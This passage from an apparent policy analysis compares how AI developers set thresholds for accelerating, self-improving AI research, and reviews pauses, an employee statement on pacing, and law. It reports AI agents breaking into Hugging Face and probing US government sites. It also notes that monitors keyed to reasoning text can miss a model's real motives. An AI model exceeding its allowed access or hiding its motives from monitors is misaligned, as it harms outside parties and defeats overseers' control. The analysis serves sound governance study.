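| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | The company observes or expects a dramatic speed-up in AI progress | Mainly a public account of the risk and of how the company is handling it |

The thresholds differ in timing. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies only after the speed-up has happened, while Anthropic's can apply before. OpenAI uses both an early sign, the superhuman agent, and a late one, the fivefold speed-up.

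The two thresholds also differ in size. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one. It estimated that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. A company progressing three times as fast as before would therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's.

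OpenAI's policy is the only one of the three that requires a halt for this kind of capability. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold and sets the standard for ending the halt. An internal group of leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic once promised to hold back training if its safeguards were not ready, but dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

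### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its current models had done.

This is a sensible way to use a threshold. If self-improvement can speed up within months, a company that waits for proof may have little time left to act. Anthropic also had good reason to expect further acceleration, because METR had found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

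However, outsiders can't check an expectation as they might check a test score. Another company could look at the same evidence, expect less progress and carry on without telling anyone. Anthropic's disclosure also doesn't oblige it to stop. And investors, who read share filings, may welcome news of rapid progress that would worry a regulator.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while staff trained smaller models to check the safeguards.

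The company said it paused because of the break-in and Astra's hacking ability, and did not mention its self-improvement threshold. So a model's actions prompted the best-known pause in AI development so far, and the rules on automated research had no visible influence.

Much of the restricted computing power moved to other models after OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra on 7 August, not during the two-week pause itself. OpenAI's figures imply that total computing power in the training work it analysed fell by only about 2% in the following week, because Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total and other models took up most of the computing power those models lost.

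Restricting one model can be worthwhile if that model is the dangerous one, but it will hardly slow a company's research if researchers can use the same chips for other work. OpenAI similarly concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use computing power that new controls free up.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first model to reach a Critical threshold, in this case for cybersecurity. The framework requires the same response as for self-improvement, which is to halt development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI found preliminary evidence of this on 7 August. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating and set out the safeguards, and it released the model soon after. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but the case suggests that a halt can be a delay of a few weeks while the company writes its own conditions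 for continuing.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are more concrete. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The trigger for a pause depends partly on what models write while they reason, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this writing doesn't always reflect a model's real motives.

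In September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. No law required either pause, and OpenAI itself decided when each would end.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is for the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories explained that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier.

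A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

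Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally from the same evening that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By this count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include other employees, such as lawyers and salespeople. They also don't show whether people who didn't sign disagreed with the statement or never saw it. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

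The signatories asked for the means to slow down but left open whether anybody should use them, so the statement is not a call to pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

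The list is good evidence that many people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they would vote to do it, and even weaker evidence that they have given up the goal. Pachocki signed in July and wrote in September that OpenAI was focusing its research on RSI. These positions are compatible, since someone who is pursuing RSI has a particularly good reason to want a way to slow it down.

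Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. The comparison is fair as a point about the burden of proof. But a stronger text would have attracted fewer signatures from inside the companies, and those signatures made this statement unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

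### Prohibition, pacing and a verified slowdown

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it (reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the newsletter, including five Nobel laureates. The ban would put the burden of proof on developers, as Soares wants, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" would let them continue until somebody uses the new tools to stop them.

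The prohibition also applies to superintelligence itself, rather than to the automated AI development that the 2026 statement addresses. A company could automate most of its research without violating the prohibition, as long as it stopped short of superintelligence. But if it was unsure how far the research would take it, it might not realize it should stop until it was too late.

Anthropic takes a narrower position than either, as it is willing to pause if other leading developers verifiably do so too. The company thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement to destroy certain missiles, as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such systems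 took decades to build.

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. Preventing a race then requires penalties as well as a way to see what everyone is doing. Anthropic, however, says it would rather slow down if it knew the others had. Reliable verification might be enough if every company felt this way, but if some would still prefer to race, an agreement also needs penalties, and the companies probably need governments to impose them.

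In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves. John Schulman, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", also preferred that companies try this voluntarily first. One obstacle is antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore asks for legal certainty that companies may work together on safety.

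*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for pauses triggered by safety tests, cites a survey of 51 experts, conducted while the question was still hypothetical, in which 93% thought that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts did not have to agree on which capabilities were dangerous enough.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to regulating automated AI research. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models they offer in the EU. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Under the code, developers should consider a model's ability to improve itself and to automate AI research when they identify risks, and they must always assess the risk of losing control of it. Companies that sign the code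 promise to continue developing a model only if they consider its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Act is binding, but companies are the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, and neither the act nor the code sets a maximum speed for AI progress.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The reporting requirement is relevant to self-improving AI because an automated researcher would work inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. As passed, neither law sets a threshold for automated AI research or requires a company to measure its progress toward recursive self-improvement.

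OpenAI has a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The main risks it covers are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which might include self-improvement. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

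Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that current laws have no mechanism for proactively checking whether laboratories follow their own plans. California could penalize a company for breaking a promise to halt in its published plan, but only if someone discovered the breach. The law may also discourage precise commitments, since a company that promises less has less it can be penalized for breaking.

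The US Congress has proposals but no comparable law. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in September 2026 that several serious proposals were taking shape and that Congress should pass something before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also wrote of fully autonomous RSI, "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." This is a clearer condition than OpenAI had given earlier that week, but the company would still decide what is safe.

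OpenAI's blueprint from June 2026 has the most detailed proposal on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Companies would have to evaluate the risks from their progress toward RSI and publicly explain how they track that progress. They would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, and independent assessors would periodically check them. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

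This would give the public much better information than it has now. The main gap is that no measurement, however alarming, would automatically trigger any action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also objects that the blueprint lists duties that must happen in sequence without stating their prerequisites. CAISI can't check a company's measurements until it has the staff and an agreed method, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure progress toward RSI. OpenAI does acknowledge that CAISI would need to take on its duties in stages.

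The US government can act quickly without a new law. In the summer of 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. But this restricted access to finished models, and a company can keep automating its research with a model that no customer can use. President Trump also seems unlikely to order a slowdown. In September, he agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

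### Precise thresholds and real risks

OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it is to find a good threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8.

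Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that an inspector with access to a model could calculate on a text the company had never seen. But it measures only the model, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss self-improvement like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its harness around an unchanged model. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

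The Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework has a similar difficulty. Its late sign is fairly exact: a generation of progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months. But if "several" means three, the company will have produced about three new generations before it can confirm that it has reached the threshold. The early sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is closer to what people fear, but honest experts could easily disagree about whether a given agent qualifies.

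AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the lower, High threshold for self-improvement to be low enough, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. That is a good property for a threshold, but this one is hard to test. It compares how researchers work today with how they worked in 2024, and few of them would now agree to work the old way for an experiment.

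A crude numerical threshold is less of a problem if crossing it only starts an investigation. Suppose a law required an outside inspection whenever a company's models improved twice as fast as they had over some earlier period. The inspectors could assess whether people at the company can still understand and correct what its AI systems are building, which is a vaguer test than a rate of improvement but a more important one. They would need the power to stop the work if they found that people could not. Some inspections would find nothing wrong and waste a few weeks. A threshold that triggered an automatic ban would have to be much higher to avoid stopping harmless research, so a dangerous system would be more likely to fall below it.
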